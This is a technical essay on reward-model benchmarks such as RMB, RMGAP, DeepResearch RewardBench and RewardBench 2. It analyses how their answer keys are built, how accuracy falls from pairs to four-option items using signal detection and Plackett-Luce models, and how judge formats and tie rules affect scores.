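Full human rankings are expensive, and several benchmarks with three or more options use language models instead to determine the correct answers. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected responses from 14 models to real user prompts. GPT-4 wrote up to five features that a good response to that prompt should have, then rated each response from 1 to 5, with half points allowed. A response was a winner if it scored higher than at least two others, which became the losers in its list. This produced 3,786 best-of-N lists, 2,109 about helpfulness and 1,677 about harmlessness. A prompt can supply several lists with different winners.

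These lists contain no cycles because numbers always form an order, but human comparisons of the same responses might still have formed some. Zhou and colleagues had three annotators compare a random sample of pairs, and GPT-4's choice matched theirs in 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, so GPT-4 did about as well as another person on helpfulness and somewhat worse on harmlessness.

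The check covered pairs, but the key in a list has to beat every other option. If people agree with 75.4% of the pairs and their disagreements are independent, they would agree with all three comparisons in a four-option item only 43% of the time (0.754³). Disagreements probably cluster, because a response that someone overrates will wrongly win several comparisons, which would raise the figure above 43%. It should still be below 75.4% unless the pairs in the lists are easier than those in the sample.

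Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, built items from long research reports written by AI agents. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 triplets and 33 quadruplets. Here too, language models set the order, by scoring the reports against detailed criteria. For one of the two source datasets a model generated the criteria, and for the other, experts wrote them. The researchers listed every possible combination of two, three or four reports on the same question and applied three filters:

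- The scores had to be consistent. For reports with four sub-scores, at least three had to follow the same order as the average. For the rest, a second model's scores had to agree with the first's.
- The reports' lengths had to be within 10% of each other, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the longest.
- The gap between the best and worst report could be at most 10 points out of 100 in one source dataset and 30 in the other, which keeps out easy items.

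Only 33 quadruplets survived, partly because all the reports in a combination have to pass together. People who had a PhD or were studying for one then compared the reports and removed items where their assessment "diverged completely" from the models'. These reviewers could reject an answer key but did not choose it, and they kept items where the disagreement was milder.

The answer keys also depend on the scoring criteria. One question is about training small language models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, or by reinforcement learning. The preferred report scored 0.556 and the other 0.333. According to Liu and colleagues, the reports covered opposite sides of the debate, and the criteria gave the most weight to explaining why distillation wins. Both reports missed the same three points. A reader who cared more about reinforcement learning could reasonably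 have preferred the other report.

### RMGAP: writing the prompt to fit the response

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, reversed the usual order by writing prompts to fit existing responses. They started with a prompt and had language models write four responses in clearly different styles, varying formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the only suitable one. In an example about defining armed robbery, a formal and very short response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, long-winded one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

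Each set of responses therefore yields four items with the same options, and each response is the key once and a distractor three times. A reward model that prefers the longest or most formal response whatever the prompt gets exactly one of the four items right, which is the chance level. Zhou and Li also added two paraphrases of each prompt to test whether a model's ranking changes with the wording. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, with 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts.

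The preferences in RMGAP are hypothetical. No user asked for the workshop explanation and then chose among the four responses. Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. Zhou and Li acknowledge that results might differ with prompts and responses written by people. Their items test whether a model can follow a stated preference. This is easier to define than what people prefer when they haven't said so, but it is also narrower.

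### RewardBench 2: one correct response and three incorrect ones

RewardBench 2 closely resembles these benchmarks, but its answer keys come from checks of correctness. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of those domains (1,763 prompts), each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the key was set |
|---|---|---|---|
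| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate | GPT-4o sorted the responses; Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to pick the same one of the four as most accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | A program checked the constraint, then researchers checked each item |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | A majority vote among model answers gave the reference answer, then researchers checked each item |
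| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the rules for that kind of request require | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then researchers checked each item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt | The distractors answer slightly altered prompts; researchers checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct | Researchers wrote and checked the items with help from AI models |

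The Ties domain needs its own scoring rule because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have more than one correct answer.

In the other five, correctness determines the key. If one response passes the check and three fail, the one that passes is better than every distractor. Nobody has to compare responses with each other, so cycles can't arise. Four checks replace three to six comparisons, and a different annotator should get the same result, at least in mathematics.

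Malik and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to test skills and saw preferences as too subjective a target. In mathematics, people would probably prefer the correct response too, but that is less certain for the added constraints. In one item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The responses give much the same explanation, and only the key has all the emojis. They point out that it isn't clear whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that ignores it. They therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar. They also dropped constraints that badly damage the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

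Some of these checks are also less objective than others. In the Factuality domain, two language models judge accuracy, and the researchers only spot-checked the results. They discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. An error that both models make would pass this filter, just as a shared preference would if they were rating style.

### Turning rankings back into pairs

Developers can also do the reverse and split a ranking into all the pairs it contains. For *Vibe-Eval* (2024), a test of models that answer questions about images, annotators looked at four responses at a time, which produced about 20,000 pairwise preferences, including ties. If each set of four supplied all six of its pairs, these preferences came from only about 3,300 sets.

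The pairs from one ranking are not independent observations. Once an annotator has ranked A above B and B above C, the pair A over C adds no information. Ranking four responses produces six pairs, which could come out in 64 ways if each were judged independently, but there are only 24 ways to rank four responses. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the annotator misreads the prompt and puts the worst response first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

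Treating pairs from the same ranking as independent makes a test look more precise than it is. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of 600 pairs right. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points. But if they come from 100 rankings of four responses, it could be as high as 4.6 points, the value for 100 independent observations. The actual standard error lies between these values and depends on how strongly the model's errors within a ranking are correlated. A simple remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

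Pairs from the same ranking share responses, which also causes a problem in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from their InstructGPT rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. The overlap is also why all the pairs and items from one ranking should go into either the training data or the test set. Otherwise, a model could train on A over B and B over C, then get credit in the test for A over C, which follows from those two pairs.

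## How a score changes with the number of options

A reward model that gets 76% of preference pairs right may get only 55% of four-option items right, even though it is no worse at telling good responses from bad ones. The size of the drop depends on how its errors are spread over the items.

### The range that pair accuracy allows

An ordinary reward model scores each response alone, so it passes a k-option item exactly when it wins all k − 1 pairs that contain the key. Zhou and Li write a four-option result as the product of three pair results, each of which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

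Suppose a model takes 100 four-option items. They contain 300 pairs of a key and a distractor, and the model loses 72 of them, so its pair accuracy is 76%. If the losses cluster, three to an item, only 24 items fail and the model scores 76% on four options too. If every loss falls in a different item, 72 items fail and it scores 28%. Any other arrangement lands between these two. In general, if p is the accuracy on pairs that contain the key and P_k the accuracy on k-option items,

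$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1-(k-1)(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; P_k \;\le\; p$$

The bounds assume only that the model scores each response separately, but both accuracies must come from the same items. For a mediocre model, the bounds are too wide to be much use, but at a pair accuracy of 95% they limit multiple-choice accuracy to between 85% and 95%.

### Why multiplying doesn't work

The pairs in a four-option item are not independent, so p³, where p is pairwise accuracy, is not a reliable estimate of four-option accuracy. For a model that guesses, p³ gives 0.5³, or 12.5%, but the model would get 25% of four-option items right.

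The pairs aren't independent because they share the key. If a model assigns scores at random, the key beats the first distractor half the time. A key that has won once probably has a fairly high score, so it beats the second distractor with probability 2/3, and a key that has won twice beats the third with probability 3/4. The product of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 is 1/4, the expected accuracy of random scoring with four options. Multiplying p by itself would be right only if the model drew a new score for the key before each comparison.

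### A formula from signal detection theory

Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked people which of several intervals contained a faint light or sound. Signal detection theory assumes that every option produces a noisy sensation and that the person picks the strongest. In *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, Bradley and Massof (2019) prefer it to item response theory, the usual tool in educational testing, because it explicitly models the choice among m options.

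For a reward model, the score takes the place of the sensation. The simplest version assumes that all scores are independent, that distractor scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that key scores have the same distribution shifted up by d, which is the key's average lead over a distractor in standard deviations.

With two options, the key wins if the difference between the two scores is positive. That difference has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

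$$P_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With k options, suppose the key's score is x. Each distractor falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all k − 1 do so with probability Φ(x) to the power k − 1. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

$$P_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

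where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For d = 1, the formulas give 76% on pairs, 63% on three options and 55% on four. For d = 0 they give exactly 1/k, the chance level.

The table converts pair accuracy into four-option accuracy.

| Pair accuracy | Lowest possible on four options | Equal-variance formula | p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 60% | 0% | 35% | 22% |
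| 70% | 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 80% | 40% | 61% | 51% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 73% |
| 95% | 85% | 88% | 86% |

The predicted drop is about 25 points near chance, 19 points at a pair accuracy of 80%, and only 7 points at 95%.

The formula depends on the shape of the noise. If the scores followed a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail at the top, the result would be

$$P_k = \frac{p}{p+(k-1)(1-p)}$$

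The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result when extended to k options with equally good distractors. It converts a pair accuracy of 76% into 51% on four options, compared with 55% under the normal version.

Key scores may also vary more or less than distractor scores. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* covers this case and has an example with accuracies of 0.74, 0.64 and 0.58 for two, three and four options. Given the two-option accuracy of 0.74, the equal-variance formula would predict 0.52 for four options instead of 0.58. *Contrast discrimination* describes a classic perception experiment in which observers gave a first and a second guess among four options. Equal variances could not explain the results, and the experimenters had to assume that the noise grew with the signal.

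### Correcting for guessing

A more familiar way to compare tests with different numbers of options is to subtract the chance level and rescale, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

$$\frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

For d = 1, the corrected score is 0.52 on pairs and 0.40 on four options. The model and the quality of the responses are the same in both cases, so the correction doesn't put the scores on the same scale.

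Correcting for guessing would work for a model that either identifies the key or picks at random. A model that identifies the key in half the items and guesses on the rest gets 75% of pairs and 62.5% of four-option items right, and its corrected score is 0.5 in both formats. A reward model with noisy scores usually has partial knowledge. It may rank the key above a weak distractor fairly reliably but still rank a strong distractor above the key, and each added distractor is another chance for that error.

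This example also shows a weakness in the equal-variance formula, which predicts that 75% accuracy on pairs becomes 54% on four options, well below 62.5%. The formula assumes that all items are equally hard. If some are easy and others are close to a coin toss, adding options lowers accuracy mainly on the hard items, and four-option accuracy is higher than the formula predicts.

### A test on the same items

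Zhou and Li's benchmark, RMGAP, allows a clean test because they report both accuracies for 24 model configurations on the same items. The predictions in the table come from applying p³ and the equal-variance formula to the published pair accuracies, and are not Zhou and Li's own.

| Model | Pair accuracy | p³ | Formula | Observed, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 34.3 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
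| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ranking all four | 58.2 | 19.7 | 33.1 | 36.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grading separately | 30.0 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

Across all 24 configurations, the formula is off by 1.3 points on average and by at most 3.7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the table. For the best reward model, cubing the pair accuracy gives an error of about 15 points. The Gumbel version predicts 43.7% for the same model, which is also less accurate than the normal version's prediction.

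The observed score is above the prediction in 22 of the 24 cases, though often only slightly. Uneven difficulty would have this effect, but the data don't rule out other causes. The score in the last row is below chance because the judge often gives two responses the same grade, and Zhou and Li count a tie as a loss.

A model with 70% pair accuracy should get about 47% on four options, and the best reward model did slightly better than that. Its low four-option score therefore mostly reflects its low pair accuracy. Zhou and Li instead take the gap between the two accuracies as a sign that reward models have trouble finding the best response among several candidates.

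Scores drop by a similar amount on RMB, the benchmark that uses GPT-4's ratings as its answer key. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results for several judges on RMB's safety and code questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on lists with several options, and the other judges' scores drop by 13 to 20 points. The lists vary in length, so no single value of k applies.

### Does the format explain RewardBench 2's lower scores?

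Malik and colleagues describe RewardBench 2 as much harder than the original RewardBench and report that models score about 20 points lower on it. It has new prompts and different domains, but most of its items also have four options rather than the original's two, and the table above suggests that this change alone could lower a typical model's score by about 20 points.

Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 reward models they trained. They started from either a Tulu 3 model, from the Allen Institute for AI's family of open chat models, or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training pairs came from the Tulu mix (about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o), the Skywork mix (about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets), or both. For three models, they deliberately flipped preference labels to get bad reward models for comparison. They did not separate the effect of the format from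 that of the prompts. The predictions below come from applying the equal-variance formula to their pairwise scores.

| No. | Starting model and training pairs | RewardBench (pairs) | Formula (four options) | RewardBench 2 | Observed minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu, both mixes | 83.7 | 67.1 | 68.5 | +1.4 |
| 2 | Tulu, both mixes | 85.9 | 70.8 | 68.0 | −2.8 |
| 3 | Tulu, both mixes | 81.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | +1.3 |
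| 4 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 78.8 | 59.3 | 60.0 | +0.7 |
| 5 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 78.5 | 58.8 | 60.0 | +1.2 |
| 6 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 78.4 | 58.7 | 59.9 | +1.2 |
| 7 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 78.7 | 59.1 | 58.9 | −0.2 |
| 8 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 76.2 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
| 9 | Tulu, Tulu mix | 77.0 | 56.6 | 49.8 | −6.8 |
| 10 | Tulu, flipped labels | 67.9 | 44.3 | 41.4 | −2.9 |
| 11 | Tulu, flipped labels | 54.2 | 29.0 | 22.1 | −6.9 |
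| 12 | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 5.8 | 6.1 | +0.3 |
| 13 | Llama, both mixes | 88.9 | 76.1 | 72.6 | −3.5 |
| 14 | Llama, both mixes | 88.6 | 75.6 | 72.1 | −3.5 |
| 15 | Llama, Tulu mix | 89.3 | 76.9 | 69.5 | −7.4 |
| 16 | Tulu, Skywork mix | 88.3 | 75.0 | 67.1 | −7.9 |
| 17 | Tulu, Skywork mix | 87.1 | 72.9 | 65.8 | −7.1 |

The average score falls by 20.2 points from one benchmark to the other, and the formula predicts a fall of 17.6. The predicted score is within 1.5 points of the actual score for eight models and about 7 or 8 points too high for five. So the format could account for most of the drop among these models, even if the new prompts are not much harder.

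The prompts may still be harder. Both overall scores average over domains of very different difficulty, and RewardBench 2's average includes the Ties domain, which has its own scoring rule. When accuracy varies between domains, applying the formula to an average gives too low a prediction, for the same reason as when accuracy varies between items. Harder prompts could be offsetting this error, which may partly explain the close matches.

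The five models at the bottom of the table all score lower than predicted. For the two trained only on Skywork pairs, one possible cause is an inflated pairwise score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers later removed 4,957 pairs from the data because they overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. This can't explain every shortfall, because model 15 was not trained on any Skywork pairs and still scores 7.4 points lower than predicted.

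The format explains much less of the drop for the strongest released models. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The formula predicts 88, so the change of format would account for about 7 of the 18.5 points. The rest must have other causes, such as harder prompts or years of tuning reward models to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect that such tuning plays a part, because scores on the two benchmarks agree less well for other developers' models than for their own.

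### When more options change the order of models

Under the equal-variance formula, a model with higher pair accuracy always has higher four-option accuracy. If two real models rank in one order on pair accuracy and the opposite order on four-option accuracy for the same items, the formula's assumptions fail for at least one of them, or the two scores count different pairs.

On MR2Bench-Video, Yang and colleagues report that Skywork-VL-Reward gets 74.4% of pairs right and IXC-2.5-Reward gets 74.0%. On four-option items, IXC-2.5-Reward scores higher, with 48.7% against 46.7%. A likely cause of the reversal is that the two scores depend on different pairs. Pair accuracy covers all six pairs in each item, including the three that don't contain the correct option.

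The pairs that don't include the best response can matter a great deal. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, and a model passes the item if it ranks A first. A model that ranks the responses A, D, C, B passes but gets only three of the six pairs right. A model that ranks them B, A, C, D fails but gets five pairs right. The first model is better for picking the best response, but the second is probably better for discarding bad ones.

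The reversal between these two reward models may still be due to chance. Two percentage points on 495 items is about 10 items. If exactly one of the two models was right on 150 of the items, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The same results include a larger reversal between two judges, with R1-Reward trailing InternVL3-8B by 3.2 points on pairs but leading it by 4.4 on four options. However, Yang and colleagues ranked the responses for these judges by counting wins in pairwise comparisons, and tied counts can lower pair accuracy.

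The change is starker for reports written by AI research agents. In DeepResearch RewardBench, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the best of 19 models on pairs, with 91.9%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81.9%. On triplets, GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1% and Gemini rose to 91.3%. With 138 triplets, the 31-point gap between them is far too large to be sampling error. Both judges read all the reports in one prompt, so a third report can change how they compare the first two, and the bounds for separate scoring don't apply.

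### Ranking all the options

Liu and colleagues also counted how often each model put all the reports in the right order, which is a stricter test. To pass a four-option item, a reward model has to correctly order the three pairs that include the best option, but a full ranking requires all six pairs. With k options, chance accuracy falls from 1/k to 1/k!, which is 1/6 for three options and 1/24, or about 4%, for four.

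| Model | Pairs | Triplets, best | Triplets, full order | Quadruplets, best | Quadruplets, full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3 | 84.8 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 80.6 | 83.3 | 70.3 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

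The last row shows a reward model that scores each report alone. Its accuracy at picking the best report rises from 66.3% on pairs to 72.7% on quadruplets, which couldn't happen if the pairs came from the same quadruplets. The three sets contain different combinations of reports, and the larger combinations may happen to be easier for this model. Comparing scores across the columns therefore mixes the effect of the format with the effect of using different reports. Comparing "best" with "full order" within a set is safer, because the items are the same.

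Liu and colleagues conclude that ranking is harder than picking the best. This is almost guaranteed when the items are the same, since a correct full order always has the right report on top. The size of the drop in each model's score is more informative. Gemini puts the right report first in about four out of five quadruplets but gets the whole order right in fewer than one in three. Qwen3-235B Instruct picks the best report nearly as often and orders the rest much better. This difference is irrelevant if the judge only has to choose a winner.

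### Sampling error

There are 33 quadruplets, so each is worth three percentage points. Qwen3-235B Thinking gets three more items right than Qwen3-235B Instruct when picking the best report, but four fewer when ranking all four. The Thinking model picked the best report in 29 of the 33 quadruplets, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 95%. These results can't show which model is the better judge.

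With n independent items and an accuracy of P, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a score is largest at 50%, so four-option scores, which tend to be closer to that, often have a slightly larger standard error than pair scores from the same number of items. But they also change more when the model's ability changes. Under the equal-variance formula with d = 1, the standard error of the estimate of d is 0.061 with 1,000 pairs and 0.050 with 1,000 four-option items. Matching the four-option test would take about 1,530 pairs. In vision research, *Two choices good, four choices better* reports that a test of depth perception in children is more efficient with four options than with two.

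The better format for a benchmark builder depends on which resource is limited. A thousand four-option items need 1,000 prompts and 4,000 responses, while 1,530 pairs need more prompts but only 3,060 responses. Four options make better use of prompts when good ones are scarce, as they are in deep research, but pairs may take less work if most of the effort goes into checking responses.

The three key-distractor pairs in a four-option item give more information than its pass or fail result. An item fails whether the key loses to one distractor or to all three, but pair accuracy distinguishes the two cases. Under the same assumptions, pair accuracy on 1,000 four-option items estimates d with a standard error of 0.045. The three pairs share a key, so they aren't independent, and the calculation has to allow for this. Reporting both item accuracy and pair accuracy requires no extra scoring.

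### Headroom and current scores

Malik and colleagues give headroom as a reason for using four options. The lower chance level can make it easier to tell a weak model from random guessing on hard domains. Four options also widen the gap between strong models. Under the formula, two models with pair accuracies of 95% and 97% would score about 88% and 93% on four options, which more than doubles the difference between them.

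Some pairwise tests leave little room for higher scores. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses to test whether it misleads the reward model, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an average of 96.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, and 93.5% even on the hard part. A version of the same model trained on less data scores 92.8% on RM-Bench. The formula converts that to 84%, close to the 84.1% this version scores on RewardBench 2, but the two tests use different prompts, so the match may be a coincidence.

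That 84.1 is the highest RewardBench 2 score in Malik and colleagues' results. The judge LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B came second with 82.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current judges can do. Malik and colleagues had each judge both choose among the four responses and rate each one separately, then reported the better result. This favours judges slightly over reward models, which had one attempt.

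The top model scores 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, which leaves little room for improvement in those domains, but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. The overall score weights all six domains equally, although Focus has 495 prompts and Ties only 102. If Ties is treated as an ordinary accuracy, the standard error of the top model's overall score is about 1.1 points, and the two smallest domains contribute more than two thirds of the variance. A two-point lead over the runner-up is therefore at best weak evidence that the top model is better.

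Averages from different papers may also cover different domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because those questions don't fit a task of choosing one response out of four. It also sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain for developing its method. Dropping Ties can change the ranking. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B 76.5 to 75.5 over all six domains, but trails 74.5 to 77.1 over the five without Ties.

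## Whether the choice among several follows from the choices between two

Suppose people compare response A with B, C and D separately and prefer A each time. Someone who uses these judgements to build a four-option item with A as the key is predicting that people would also pick A from all four, a choice nobody was asked to make.

This prediction can fail in two ways. Someone's preference between A and B may change when they also see C and D. And even if nobody's preferences change, the response that wins every pair may not be the one that the largest number of people like best.

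### A winner that few people like best

Take the four retirement toasts again, where A is warm, B is funny, C is formal and D is generic. Suppose 100 people rank them like this:

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | B | A | C | D |
| 33 | C | A | B | D |
| 32 | A | B | C | D |

The warm toast (A) wins every pair, by 65 to 35 against B, 67 to 33 against C and 100 to 0 against D, so an item built from these pairs has A as its correct answer. But if the 100 people each pick a favourite from the full list, B gets 35 votes, C gets 33 and A gets 32. Everyone ranks A first or second, which is enough here to win every pair, but fewer people rank it first than B or C.

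Either answer could be the right one. A company that has to give everyone the same toast might want A, since a majority would rather have it than any single alternative. Users of a website that shows all four would pick B most often. A score on such items therefore measures agreement with pairwise majorities, which is different from agreement with the most common first choice.

### Luce's choice axiom and the Plackett-Luce model

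Choices between two options would reliably predict the choice among several if the independence of irrelevant alternatives held, meaning that the choice between A and B doesn't depend on whether C is available. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated this assumption exactly for choices that vary between occasions or people. Under his choice axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B is the same in every set that contains both. If A is chosen 1.5 times as often as B when they are the only options, it is still chosen 1.5 times as often as B when others are added.

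The axiom amounts to giving each option a positive weight v. The probability of choosing A from a set S is then A's share of the total weight:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{v_A}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

With two options, and with each weight written as e to the power of a score, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, C in 75% and D in 90%. Weights of 9, 6, 3 and 1 reproduce these figures, because 9/15 is 60%, 9/12 is 75% and 9/10 is 90%. Dividing each weight by their total, 19, gives the probabilities in the last column.

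| Response | Weight | Share of wins against A | Chosen from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | – | 47% |
| B | 6 | 40% | 32% |
| C | 3 | 25% | 16% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 5% |

A is the most popular choice, although more than half of people would pick something else. Under Luce's axiom, a response that wins all its pairs has the largest weight, so it is also the most popular choice from the full set.

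The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices made with the same weights. First place is chosen from all four responses, second place from the remaining three, and so on. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is 9/19 × 6/10 × 3/4, or about 21%.

Pairwise data can test only part of this. The weights in the example predict that B beats C in 6/9 of comparisons, or 67%, and annotators can check that. But even if the weights fit all six pairs perfectly, nobody has observed a choice among all four options. The toast voters show how predicting that choice from the pairs can fail. A is almost twice as popular as B when voters compare only those two, but slightly less popular than B when they choose from the full list. Each voter's ranking satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the group violates Luce's axiom because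 its members have different tastes.

### Near-duplicate responses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to the axiom in 1960, using the example of someone choosing among a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. In a later version of the example, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's formula gives each option a third of the commuters, so the number of drivers falls. But half would presumably still drive, and the other half would split between the buses.

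Near-duplicates are common among AI responses because a chatbot that answers the same prompt twice often writes much the same thing. Suppose 55% of people prefer response B to A, and C is B with a few words changed. Under Luce's formula, 29% would choose A from the three, and 35% each would choose B and C. But if people first decide between A's approach and the one B and C share, A keeps its 45%, and B and C get about 27% each. A is then the most popular of the three, even though most people prefer either of the others to A in a pairwise comparison.

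Near-duplicates affect a reward model differently, because it will probably give B and C almost the same score. A key that outscores one therefore usually outscores the other. The equal-variance formula predicts that a pair accuracy of 76% falls to 63% with a second distractor, but if the second distractor nearly copies the first, accuracy stays close to 76%. A four-option item whose distractors are all alike may be barely harder than a pair.

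### Inferior responses that change the choice

A near-duplicate takes votes from the option it resembles. Psychologists have also reported an opposite pattern, the attraction effect. Suppose a detailed answer and a brief one are equally popular, and someone adds a third that is as long as the detailed one but contains less. Hardly anyone should want the third answer, but it may make the detailed one look better by comparison and raise its share from 50% to, say, 60%. No set of weights in Luce's formula can produce this increase, because under that formula a new option can only lower the probabilities of the others.

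Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982, in experiments where people chose a product, such as a beer or a car. Many later studies found it too, but in 2014 two groups published failed replications. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect appeared mainly when numbers described every attribute of a product. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found few reliable effects in dozens of attempts with pictures and verbal descriptions. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option is clearly worse than another and not to have a firm preference already.

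AI responses are prose without numerical attributes, so they are closer to the conditions in which the effect failed to appear. But benchmark builders sometimes deliberately create distractors that are slightly worse than a good response. For some of the Factuality items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instructed chatbots to make subtle factual errors. The answer key for those items comes from an accuracy check, so a shift in people's choices wouldn't change it. The effect would be more likely to change an answer key based on human choices among such responses.

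Whether context changes people's choices among AI responses is largely an open question. A direct test needs judgements of the same responses both in pairs and in longer lists. The MR2Bench data don't provide this, because annotators ranked lists for the image prompts and compared pairs for the video prompts. A modest study would be enough. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B in a pair, but when the two appear in a list of four, only 50% of those who choose either one choose A. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 390 choices of A or B in each condition. If a third of the people who see the list choose C or D, the list condition needs about 580 participants.

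### Four ways to use a judge

Researchers can easily run this experiment with AI judges by showing a judge the same responses one at a time, in pairs and in a list. The table gives the number of calls to the judge for one four-option item. The counts for pairs and tournaments include showing each pair in both orders, a common precaution against position bias.

| Method | Calls | How it produces a winner |
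|---|---|---|
| Rate each response alone | 4 | The highest rating wins |
| Compare every pair | 12 | The response with the most wins |
| Run a knockout tournament | 6 | The last response left |
| Show the full list | 1 | The judge names the best |

### Rating singly or comparing two

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of what it knows about a user. Five judges evaluated 403 pairs, each with an appropriate response and a matching one that contains an error. When the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

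The 26-point gap comes mostly from ties. The judges rated the wrong response higher in only about 1% of pairs, and counting ties as half right raises the rating score to 81%. Direct comparison forces them to choose in the tied cases, and if their other verdicts stayed the same, they chose correctly in about 72% of those cases.

A finer rating scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate RewardBench responses one at a time. Taking its most probable rating produced ties in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. The model apparently kept giving the same few ratings. On the 9-point scale, averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, picked the right response in 72% of the tied pairs.

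Comparison also has an advantage outside chat. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had language models judge how well simulated agents performed a task. The judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing two runs than when scoring each one, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. Comparisons were near chance when two failed runs were almost equally bad.

When a judge rates the four responses to a RewardBench 2 item separately, from 1 to 10, those that tie for the top rating share the credit. The judge earns half a point if the correct response ties for first place with one incorrect response, a third of a point if it ties with two, and a quarter if it ties with all three. A judge that rates every response 8 therefore scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

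This rule matters because Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several of the four responses the same rating. If the key gets 8 and the distractors get 8, 6 and 5, RewardBench 2 gives half a point, while RMGAP, which counts a tie as a loss, would give none. RewardBench 2 publishes the higher of a judge's score from these ratings and its score from picking among all four responses at once, so two judges next to each other in the ranking may have performed different tasks.

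### Picking from the full list

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes close to directly testing whether a judge's choices in a list follow from its choices in pairs. They took 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o compare each prompt's responses two at a time, then rank all seven together. The rankings agreed with its pairwise verdicts in 86.1% of pairs.

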